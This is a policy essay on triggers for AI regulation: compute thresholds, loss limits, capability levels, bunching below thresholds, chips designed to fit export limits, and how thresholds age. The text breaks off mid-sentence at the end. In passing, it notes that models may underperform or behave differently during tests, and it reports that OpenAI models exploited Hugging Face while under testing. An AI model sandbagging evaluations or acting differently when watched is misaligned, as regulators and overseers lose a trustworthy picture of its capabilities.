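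Company frameworks can handle distillation better, since they are based on what the distilled model can do. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a model distilled from one below its High capability threshold, unless it has reason to believe the new model is significantly more capable than the original. This is sensible, but it depends on the company noticing the increase.

Existing rules are clearer about developers who reuse an earlier model. California counts later training toward a model's compute total, so Larch's maker could not lower that total by calling its reinforcement learning a separate project. The EU's one-third guideline deals with other companies that modify Larch.

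Combining models is harder to classify. Harned, writing when Executive Order 14110 was in force, describes researchers who linked six openly available models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark, though each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could add the six totals or treat each model separately. Adding them seems much fairer if one company trained all six for this purpose than if a student downloaded them and wrote a short program to connect them.

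One alternative is to limit the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable, which avoids having to assign compute to particular models. It still requires deciding which activities count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything a company does would be simplest and hardest to evade. They prefer to exempt some work, such as narrow safety research, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

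In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run. They argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of this accounting, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for most purposes, but the figure is an estimate for a proposed system, and companies may find loopholes its designers missed.

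Motive is hard to prove in any of these cases. Developers distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, and they reuse old models because starting again is wasteful. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but nothing in its disclosure suggests that it did so to avoid regulation. It is reasonable to expect developers to use distillation to evade a threshold, but this remains a prediction.

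### Making the loss look worse

If regulation limited how low a model's loss could go, its developer would want a higher loss, which normally means a worse model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that developers could change how they train a model to raise its loss without weakening it, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Customers never see the loss, but they would soon notice if the model wrote worse software, so a developer that weakened its product to stay under a limit would lose sales.

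Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project agree, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that developers could game pre-training perplexity. They give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite and make it the worst model in the world by this measure.

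That would fool nobody, and Larsen and colleagues think egregious gaming would most likely be noticed. Competent auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues also think loss is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete measurement.

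Some changes are harder to judge because a developer might make them for honest reasons. It might train a model to predict several tokens at once, adopt an unusual way of dividing text into tokens, or choose training data that happens to worsen the loss in a way that auditors can't easily undo. Larsen and colleagues accept that it may be unclear whether such a change counts as gaming. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party applies it and improves the standard over time. Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who would do this.

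Davidmanheim similarly argues that loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, although a developer could easily sabotage a model's results on a particular set of test data. Keeping the test text secret would help against that, but not against a model whose predictions were worse on all kinds of text. A developer also needs accurate loss figures for its own forecasts, so one that reported false figures would probably have to keep the true ones, and an auditor or whistleblower might find them.

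Auditors could do much less about a developer that obeyed the limit but improved its models in other ways. Ivanov estimates that open models make about half their usual yearly progress at the same loss, which suggests how much room this would leave. Improving models this way requires no deception, and Kaplan thinks it could make AI less safe. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that pushed developers to rely on more of these environments could therefore reduce one risk while increasing another.

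### How the triggers compare

Evaluation scores are also unreliable because models may underperform or behave differently during tests. But developers have a commercial reason to want high scores. If Larch's maker advertises Larch as the world's best model at mathematics, it can't easily tell a regulator that Larch scores badly on a general capability index. This discourages developers from understating skills that customers pay for. It does little to stop them from understating a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, because no respectable company would advertise a high score on that.

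| Trigger | What gaming costs the developer | Who holds the evidence | Could an outsider detect it? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company's own level** | Some criticism, and perhaps a fine | The company | Only if the company publishes enough | Documented disputes and rewrites |
| **AGI or superintelligence** | Mostly lawyers' fees | The developer, until release | Yes, but people may never agree on the answer | Documented in a contract |
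| **Training compute** | Little to relabel work, more to redesign a project | The company and its data centres | Large misstatements, from chips and electricity | Predicted |
| **Pretraining loss** | Almost nothing | The company | Only with access to the model and its training | Predicted, since no limit exists |
| **Index of finished models** | Lost sales, if the product really is weaker | Anyone who can use the model | Yes, by repeating public tests | Predicted |
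| **Test for a dangerous ability** | Little, if the developer runs the test | Mainly the company | Sometimes, with expert testers and good access | Disputed, in xAI's honesty test |

The contract in the second row is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, in which the two companies replaced a definition of AGI based on capabilities with one based on profit.

Company levels have the longest list of documented disputes, but this is partly because they are easier to scrutinize. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, while a company that left a tenth of its training compute out of its total might never be caught. Companies have also had years to argue over their own levels, whereas the American compute laws are new. So far those laws require mostly paperwork, which gives companies little reason to devise elaborate ways around them.

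If crossing 10^26 FLOP could delay a product by six months, developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below it. When American export controls set a strict numerical limit, chip makers designed chips that fell just below it.

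## What happens to developers just above and just below a threshold?

A developer just above a threshold bears the full cost of the duties that start there, while one just below bears none. Some developers that would have gone slightly over therefore have a reason to stay below it. Economists call the resulting cluster just below the threshold "bunching." Whether a developer stays below depends on what it would save and what it would give up by doing so.

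### The arithmetic of stopping short

Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million, whether a developer passes the compute threshold by a hair or by a factor of ten. Suppose also that each tenfold rise in training compute is worth $40 million to Larch's maker, after paying for the chips. Training with *x* times the threshold amount, instead of stopping at the threshold, then brings in an extra 40 × log₁₀ *x* million dollars. Crossing is worthwhile only if

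40 × log₁₀ *x* > 5, or *x* > 10^(5/40) ≈ 1.33

Larch's training uses 1.1 times the EU compute threshold. The extra tenth is worth about $1.7 million, so its maker would be about $3.3 million better off if it trimmed the run to stay below the threshold. The trimmed Larch would be almost as capable and no less dangerous, but its maker would not have to evaluate it.

For a leading company, a tenfold rise in compute might be worth $1 billion. The same $5 million would then affect its plans only if they called for between 1 and 10^(5/1000), or about 1.01, times the threshold. A cliff therefore distorts the plans of marginal developers far more than those of the leaders, whom regulators usually worry about most.

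These figures probably understate the effect. A developer normally adds compute until more would no longer pay for itself, so cutting the last part of the run loses almost no profit. If the $40 million is the value before chip costs, and those costs rise in proportion to compute, the top of the range rises from 1.33 to about 2.4 times the threshold. For the leading company, it rises from 1.01 to about 1.17 times the threshold.

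The amount of bunching also depends on how high the threshold is. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its listed speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million. A $5 million compliance bill would add more than a third to the cost of the first run and less than 4% to that of the second. The same duties would therefore cause much less bunching at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP than at the European threshold of 10^25.

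The $5 million is illustrative, and the true figure must differ a lot between laws. If California's light duties for an ordinary frontier developer took two employees at $300,000 a year each, Larch's maker would stay below the threshold only if it had planned to train with less than about 1.04 times that amount. If the EU's heavier duties took twenty employees at the same pay, they would cost $6 million, and the limit would rise to 1.41 times. Only the extra cost of complying matters, so a company that already tests its models and guards them well has less to save by staying below the threshold.

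California has a second threshold, at $500 million in yearly revenue, above which a frontier developer counts as "large" and takes on additional duties. Suppose those duties cost $5 million and the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. A company that would otherwise bring in slightly more than $500 million, up to $525 million, would make more profit by turning away sales to stay at the threshold. But few companies can control their revenue that precisely, and a fast-growing one would pass the threshold within weeks anyway.

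### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on the effects of thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 workers. These firms must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of the payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow stricter procedures for mass layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of firms reporting 49 workers and a sharp drop at 50.

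Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the French laws from the distribution of firm sizes. The number of firms normally falls along a regular curve as size increases. A fixed cost starting at 50 workers would produce a spike just below the threshold and a gap just above it, after which the curve would resume. A cost that rose with each worker would also reduce the number of firms at every larger size. The French data show this reduction, and they estimate that the rules cost regulated firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

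A later study, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), suggests that much of the spike comes from firms under-reporting their size. Firms declare their own size on tax returns and run little risk if the number is wrong. Payroll records are much harder to falsify, because they list every employee and errors bring heavy fines. When the researchers recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on.

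Declaring a false headcount seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49. Unions looking for firms without a council could usually see only the declared figure.

This weakens the case that French firms stayed small to avoid the law, though it doesn't settle the matter. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data, which showed a smaller jump, and found similar costs because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms. Both studies imply that a threshold based on self-reported numbers will distort the reports. AI developers calculate their own training compute, so a cluster of models at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP might mean that developers had used less compute or only that they had reported less. A regulator would need the equivalent of payroll records, such as a data centre's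 logs, to tell which.

### Chips designed to fit the limit

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, the rule covered chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

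Because a chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, Nvidia needed to change only one number. It sold China a version called the A800, with the connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the other main specifications virtually unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia then made the H800, a Chinese version of the newer H100 with about half the connection speed, according to Data Center Dynamics. It had a strong reason to make these chips, since it had expected $400 million in sales to China in a single quarter, Fortune (2023) reports. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them.

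All this was legal. The slower connection made the chips somewhat worse for large training runs, in which thousands of chips must constantly share results. But the US government concluded that chips below the limit could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and rewrote the test a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the new test no longer used connection speed, the measure Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around.

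The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) based the new test on the performance score and on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density was added to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips.

| Data-centre chips bound for China | Performance score | Performance density |
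|---|---|---|
| **Licence needed, usually refused** | 4,800 or more | Any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| **25 days' notice to the government** | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| **Neither** | Anything lower | Anything lower |

With a score of 4,992, the A800 now needed a licence. Rhodium Group, a research firm, read the change as a warning to chip makers against designing for the Chinese market, because the rules would eventually cover those chips too. Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the H20. It did 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its density of about 2.9 was also just under the threshold of 3.2. The middle tier had made the consequences more gradual, but Nvidia still designed its chip to fall below the lowest threshold.

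Since then, the limits have moved in both directions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering licences case by case for chips scoring under 21,000, if their memory was also below a set speed and the seller met other conditions. Its example, Nvidia's H200, has about three times the A800's score. A company that had followed Rhodium's advice would have missed this opportunity.

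The newest rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies access to a combined score of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 750 H100s. Spreading the chips over several buildings doesn't avoid the rule, which counts data centres that work together as one. But the law firm suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computers serving Chinese customers from the rest, so disputes may shift to what counts as separate.

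The chip case is strong evidence that engineers can build to fit a numerical limit within months. It is weaker evidence of how many AI developers would do so under present laws, because Nvidia stood to lose a market worth more than a billion dollars a year, whereas a developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP in California has to publish some documents. A treaty or statute that forbids training above a limit would be more comparable to the chip case.

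### Do model developers bunch?

Public data can't show whether developers have held models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Garicano and colleagues had records on hundreds of thousands of French firms, but few developers can afford training runs this large, and many of them keep their compute secret. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. Errors that large would hide a cluster of models between 0.9 and 1 times the threshold. Garicano and colleagues calculated that if recorded firm sizes were typically off by a factor of about 1.65, the effect of the French law would be almost impossible to see on a graph.

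Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is the strongest available hint of bunching below the threshold, but it isn't convincing evidence. Some of those models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, and a company trying only to avoid the law would have no reason to stop so far below the threshold. If the company had already trained a larger model, keeping another one small would also do little to reduce its obligations in California, because it would still have its other duties as a frontier developer.

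A regulator could look for bunching if developers reported the compute used for every large run, including those somewhat below the threshold. It would then compare the number of models just under the threshold with the number just over it, before and after the law took effect. Because there are so few models, it would also have to ask developers why they used the amount of compute they did.

### Cliffs at capability levels

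Named stages also create sudden jumps in requirements, and some are larger than those in the compute laws. Anthropic applied a package of new safeguards to Claude Opus 4 all at once, and OpenAI held back a paid product, full access to GPT-5.3-Codex for use in other companies' software.

Unlike a company approaching a compute threshold, a company approaching a capability threshold can't tell exactly where the line is. Suppose a company must spend $20 million on safeguards if its model, Larch, scores at least 80% on a test of 50 virology problems. Chance affects the score, so the company's expected cost rises fairly smoothly with Larch's true ability.

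| Share of such problems Larch would solve in the long run | Chance of scoring 80% or more | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26% | $5 million |
| 80% | 58% | $12 million |
| 85% | 88% | $18 million |

Making Larch slightly worse at virology therefore lowers the expected cost only a little and doesn't guarantee that the company avoids the $20 million, which removes most of the reason to aim just below the threshold. But after the test the company still pays either $20 million or nothing, and two equally capable models can get opposite results. This all-or-nothing outcome also puts pressure on the people who interpret the evidence, because a committee that wants to stay under a capability level can find the evidence inconclusive without any change to the model. A chip designer who wants to stay under a limit has to change the chip.

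### Should duties rise gradually?

In a 2014 article, "Smooth and Bumpy Laws", the legal scholar Adam Kolber made the general case against abrupt jumps in legal consequences. A law is smooth if a small change in what someone did leads to a small change in what happens to them, and bumpy if a small change sometimes makes no difference and sometimes an enormous one. For example, a driver who was slightly too careless may owe millions in damages, while one who took slightly more care owes nothing. Blame and danger usually come in degrees, so Kolber thinks consequences should too, unless there is a good reason for the jump. Eisenberg observes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that criminal law is nevertheless full of such jumps.

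A precise rule can have fairly smooth results, as an income tax does, so preferring smooth results is different from preferring flexible standards to precise rules. Kolber (2016) warns against confusing the two in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020), he adds that smoothing makes the law less vulnerable to lines in the wrong place. If Larch's maker estimates its compute 10% too high or too low, a cliff can erase a $5 million bill or create one. If the bill instead started at zero and rose by $5 million with each tenfold increase in compute, the same error would change it by about $200,000.

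Such a slope would also remove the reason to stop at the threshold. Each tenfold rise is worth $40 million to Larch's maker and would cost $5 million in extra duties, so every part of the rise is worth eight times what it costs. Several small steps would weaken the reason to stop but not remove it. The table compares three ways of charging the same $5 million for a tenfold rise, with the five steps spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

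| Compute, as a multiple of the threshold | One cliff | Five steps of $1 million | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $5 million | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| 1.3 | $5 million | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

If developers are spread evenly along the logarithmic scale, five steps cause as many of them to stop short as a single threshold does. Each step affects only developers within about 6% above it, since 10^(1/40) is about 1.06, but there are five places to bunch instead of one. Each developer that stops short trims its training run by at most 6%, instead of up to 25%.

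Japan's fuel-economy target for cars drops in steps as weight increases, so a manufacturer can get an easier target by making a car slightly heavier. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, compared the number of cars at each weight with the smooth pattern they would expect without the steps. They estimate that manufacturers made 10% of vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars kill more people outside them, and Ito and Sallee estimate the resulting loss at about $1 billion a year.

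The American fuel-economy standard uses a slope based on a car's size instead of steps based on its weight. Carmakers therefore have no particular size to aim for, but making any car slightly larger still gets them an easier target. Similarly, a graduated duty based on compute would give every developer above the starting point a small incentive to use less compute, or to report less. Because compute is only a proxy for danger, some of the effort would go into getting the same capability from fewer operations, which would reduce the duty without reducing the danger.

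Many safety duties are also hard to divide. A regulator can scale the hours that outside experts spend attacking a model, the number of tests, the frequency of audits or a fee that pays for inspectors, but it can't usefully require part of an incident report or theft protection for only half of a model's parameters. A sensible design might begin with inexpensive, indivisible duties such as notification, then scale up the testing. The chip rule's middle tier, with its 25 days' notice, worked in a similar way.

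The strongest reply to Kolber is that bright lines are easier to apply. With a single cut-off, a regulator needs to know only which side a model is on, and for most models that is obvious. Data-centre records that put a training run between 2 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP are enough to show that it is over the EU threshold and under the American ones. With a slope, the same uncertainty would leave about $2 million of the bill open to dispute, and every developer above the starting point would have grounds for a dispute. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and another argued that simpler controls would work better. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed with the first comment but simplified the calculation. Kolber accepts that lawmakers can't always smooth the law easily.

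His argument also depends on the danger rising smoothly. If a model becomes dangerous only when it can finish a whole attack, a jump in obligations near that point would match a jump in risk. But a compute threshold is unlikely to fall at that point.

Phase-in periods do less to reduce bunching. French firms had a year to comply after passing 50 workers, and that year began only once they had been above the threshold for at least 12 months in the previous three years, but there was still a spike in the number of firms with 49 workers. Postponing a $5 million cost by a year, at 10% interest, reduces it to about $4.5 million in today's money, and the range in which Larch's maker would stop short shrinks only from 1.33 to 1.30. A delay gives companies time to understand their duties and hire people, but it can also defeat the purpose of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused a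 long delay in 2022 because Chinese buyers could have used six months to stockpile equipment. An AI developer could similarly hurry to release a model before its duties began.

A company that adds a safety margin, for example by applying safeguards at 60% on a test instead of 80%, is less likely to miss a dangerous model, but its costs jump just as much at the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold may even increase bunching just below it, because it reaches smaller developers, for whom a fixed cost matters more.

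An easier remedy is for the EU to use its power to designate models below the threshold. If Larch's maker trimmed its run to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and still faced a one-in-five chance of designation, staying below would save it an expected $4 million instead of $5 million, and the range would fall from 1.33 to 1.26. The effect would be larger if the Commission routinely scrutinized models just under the threshold. Developers would then be less certain of their position, as they are whenever a regulator has discretion, but the uncertainty would fall mainly on those that had chosen to stop just below the threshold.

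## Which triggers act too late, and how can they keep up?

Training compute gives the earliest warning of any trigger, but a fixed compute threshold can go out of date within about two years. Tests of finished models track ability better, but their results come months later. A trigger based on AGI could act even later, because experts might not agree that a system qualified until people had been using it for years.

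### When each trigger can take effect

Each trigger depends on a fact that the maker of the imaginary language model Larch learns at a different time before or after its November launch.

| Trigger | When Larch's maker knows | Distance from the November launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | January, from its plans | 10 months before |
| **Pretraining loss** | June, or earlier as a forecast from small runs | 5 months before |
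| **Test scores and capability levels** | September | 2 months before |
| **Release** | November | None |
| **Number of users** | The following spring | About 5 months after |
| **A full calendar year of sales** | The second January after launch | 14 months after |
| **AGI** | When experts agree | Perhaps years after, or never |

An early trigger helps only if the duty also starts early. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission could learn about Larch almost as soon as the company books its chips. In California, a frontier developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until release, so for that report, the compute threshold gives the public no more warning than a trigger at release would.

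### Models that a company uses before release

Larch's maker can use the finished model for its own projects in September, two months before anyone can buy it. During that time, a thief could copy Larch, or Larch could speed up research on its successor or do damage by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so a duty that began at release would not have applied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI companies examine internal use for this reason.

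The EU's AI Act may have a gap for models used only inside a company. According to one of its recitals, a company has not placed its own model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used Larch only to design its successor could argue that most of the Act's duties did not yet apply.

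The gap can widen when a company is careful about releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. A release-based rule would not have required that delay. Under such a rule, a company could withhold a model from customers and use it internally for a year without any obligation to the public.

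Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would partly close this gap. A developer would publish a system card only when it offered a model for general access, but it would also publish a risk report every six months, covering any "substantially riskier" models in internal use. If Larch's maker published a report on 1 September and finished Larch the next day, the public might still have to wait until March to read about it. California's summaries of internal risks come quarterly, but they go to the state instead of the public.

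### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate of a halving every eight months. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

in two years. That is exactly what Larch took, and about a ninth of the American thresholds. After four years, the ability will need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what Alder, the imaginary pathogen specialist, took. If an H100 chip still rents for $2 an hour, the price of the training run will fall from about $140 million to $16 million in two years and to less than $2 million in four. To keep covering the same ability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by two thirds every year.

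*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article that broadly supports such thresholds, recommends that each one come with a way of updating it. The article also suggests that a threshold may be tolerable when somewhat out of date, because developers with the most compute have usually reached new abilities first. If the law covers them, governments have a year or two to study the danger and build defences before smaller developers catch up. But this depends on the leading developers' models exceeding the threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not above 10^26.

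### More models above the line

Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because developers are also using more compute each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass various thresholds by the end of 2028. They estimated that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The brackets in the table give their 90% intervals.

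| End of year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

On these median figures, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, and about 34 would pass 10^26. Kumar and Manning conclude that governments will need either to hire more staff and place lighter duties on the less risky models, or to narrow the rule.

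The forecast for 10^25 has held up fairly well so far. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above that threshold and 22 more that it couldn't rule out, roughly on course for 45 by December. The forecast for 10^26 looks less secure. Epoch AI's list included only two models estimated to exceed it, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

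Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the medians may be too high, but there isn't enough public data to tell, because many developers keep their compute secret. Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from benchmark scores, and in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with unusual efficiency, by a factor of 4.6.

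Counting models also overstates the regulator's work. One company may train ten models, but many duties in the American laws, such as writing a safety framework, apply only once per company.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States has already had to update a threshold like this. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and raised the limit for civilian buyers in those countries many times.

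| Year | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, mainly because ordinary business machines kept reaching it. In 1999, the export rules treated Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer, so Apple ran a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. The president had to wait 180 days before changing the computing speed at which exporters had to notify the government. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000 to speed up revisions. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure that suited modern designs better.

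These revisions followed the market more than the danger. A calculation that helped a weapons designer in 1996 was just as helpful in 2002, but by then the designer could buy a machine to run it almost anywhere, so there was little point in restricting it. AI thresholds will probably face similar pressure to rise. Companies newly covered by a threshold will complain to their representatives, while a dangerous model below it may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

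### Who can change the number?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that even the early government actions of 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. If the compute needed for an ability falls to a third in that year, a compute threshold that was right at the start is three times too high by the end.

The EU has the faster procedure on paper. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers granted by the legislature. The rule takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission can raise or lower the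 threshold, but the Act sets no deadline for its decision. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU left the Act's systemic-risk duties unchanged when it simplified the law in the summer of 2026.

California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. It must make them each year from January 2027. If it recommended a lower threshold that month, the legislature might pass a bill in September, and the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by two thirds, so the new threshold would already be a year out of date.

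Anthropic's framework would have a federal agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that the agency could also write rules to keep the guidance current. Either would be quicker than passing a new statute, but a developer might plan a year-long project under one threshold and finish it under another. Acting quickly also has risks. Ziosi and others write in Carnegie's report on SB 53 that acting too early can entrench a policy that doesn't work, while acting too late leaves society exposed.

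### A lower threshold for large American developers

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a federal compute threshold one-tenth of California's. Its framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

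David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the threshold is too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. In November, Sacks argued that small developers would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that leading models are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

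Most start-ups would be exempt under the June framework. A company with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending could train Larch, or a model ten times larger, without taking on any duties. If the bill dropped the size test, Sacks would have a much better case, because a run of 10^25 FLOP already costs only about $14 million. The spokesperson's statement suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the test is still there.

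A start-up with a popular coding tool could pass $500 million in revenue while its model was far behind the best, and would then face the same testing duties as Google. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so it will probably cover more companies each year.

But Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models doesn't fit Anthropic's disclosure. Some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold near 10^27 would have missed them. This is a good argument for 10^25. It also means Anthropic is asking for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's claim that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier developers. But a rule that burdens Anthropic can still benefit it if the same duties are harder on a rival with a tenth of its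 revenue.

### Testing whatever passes the filter

Amodei's June proposal uses compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute filter, a regulator would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that predictably pose no risk, and that start-ups would suffer most. It suggests setting the threshold just above the compute used by models already known to be safe. The regulator would test the models that cross the threshold and raise it if they proved harmless.

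That works until a test finds a dangerous ability. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon, later models trained with less compute will be able to do the same, and the regulator will have to lower the threshold instead. Transformer doesn't settle which way thresholds should move in the long run, and its argument covers only detecting an ability when it first appears.

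Adding tests to a compute threshold reduces false alarms, because Larch can pass them and go on sale. Alder still goes untested, because it took too little compute to trigger the tests. Adding the tests also makes the most important decision depend on evidence that arrives after training.

The timing then depends largely on how strong that evidence has to be. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The June framework had suggested letting an agency act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and its general test did not mention imminence.

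Imminence makes some sense as a test for hacking, because a model might be able to start an attack immediately. It is a poor test for biological weapons, because a user might need a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon. A court could find that the danger was not imminent for most of that year, and by the time it became imminent, the user would already have the advice. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise it.

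### Thresholds that move with the leaders

A relative threshold solves the problem of rising model numbers by covering only models close to the current leaders. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would identify the largest model at the start of each three-month period. Until the next period, the rule would cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Developers would know the threshold at the start of each period, but a company planning a ten-month project would have to guess what it would be when the project ended.

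Their forecast of about 15 new models a year is stable largely because of their assumptions. They give about 90% of training compute to models within a factor of ten of the largest one. If the largest model takes a share *s* of all training compute, and models in this group are on average *a* times its size, then

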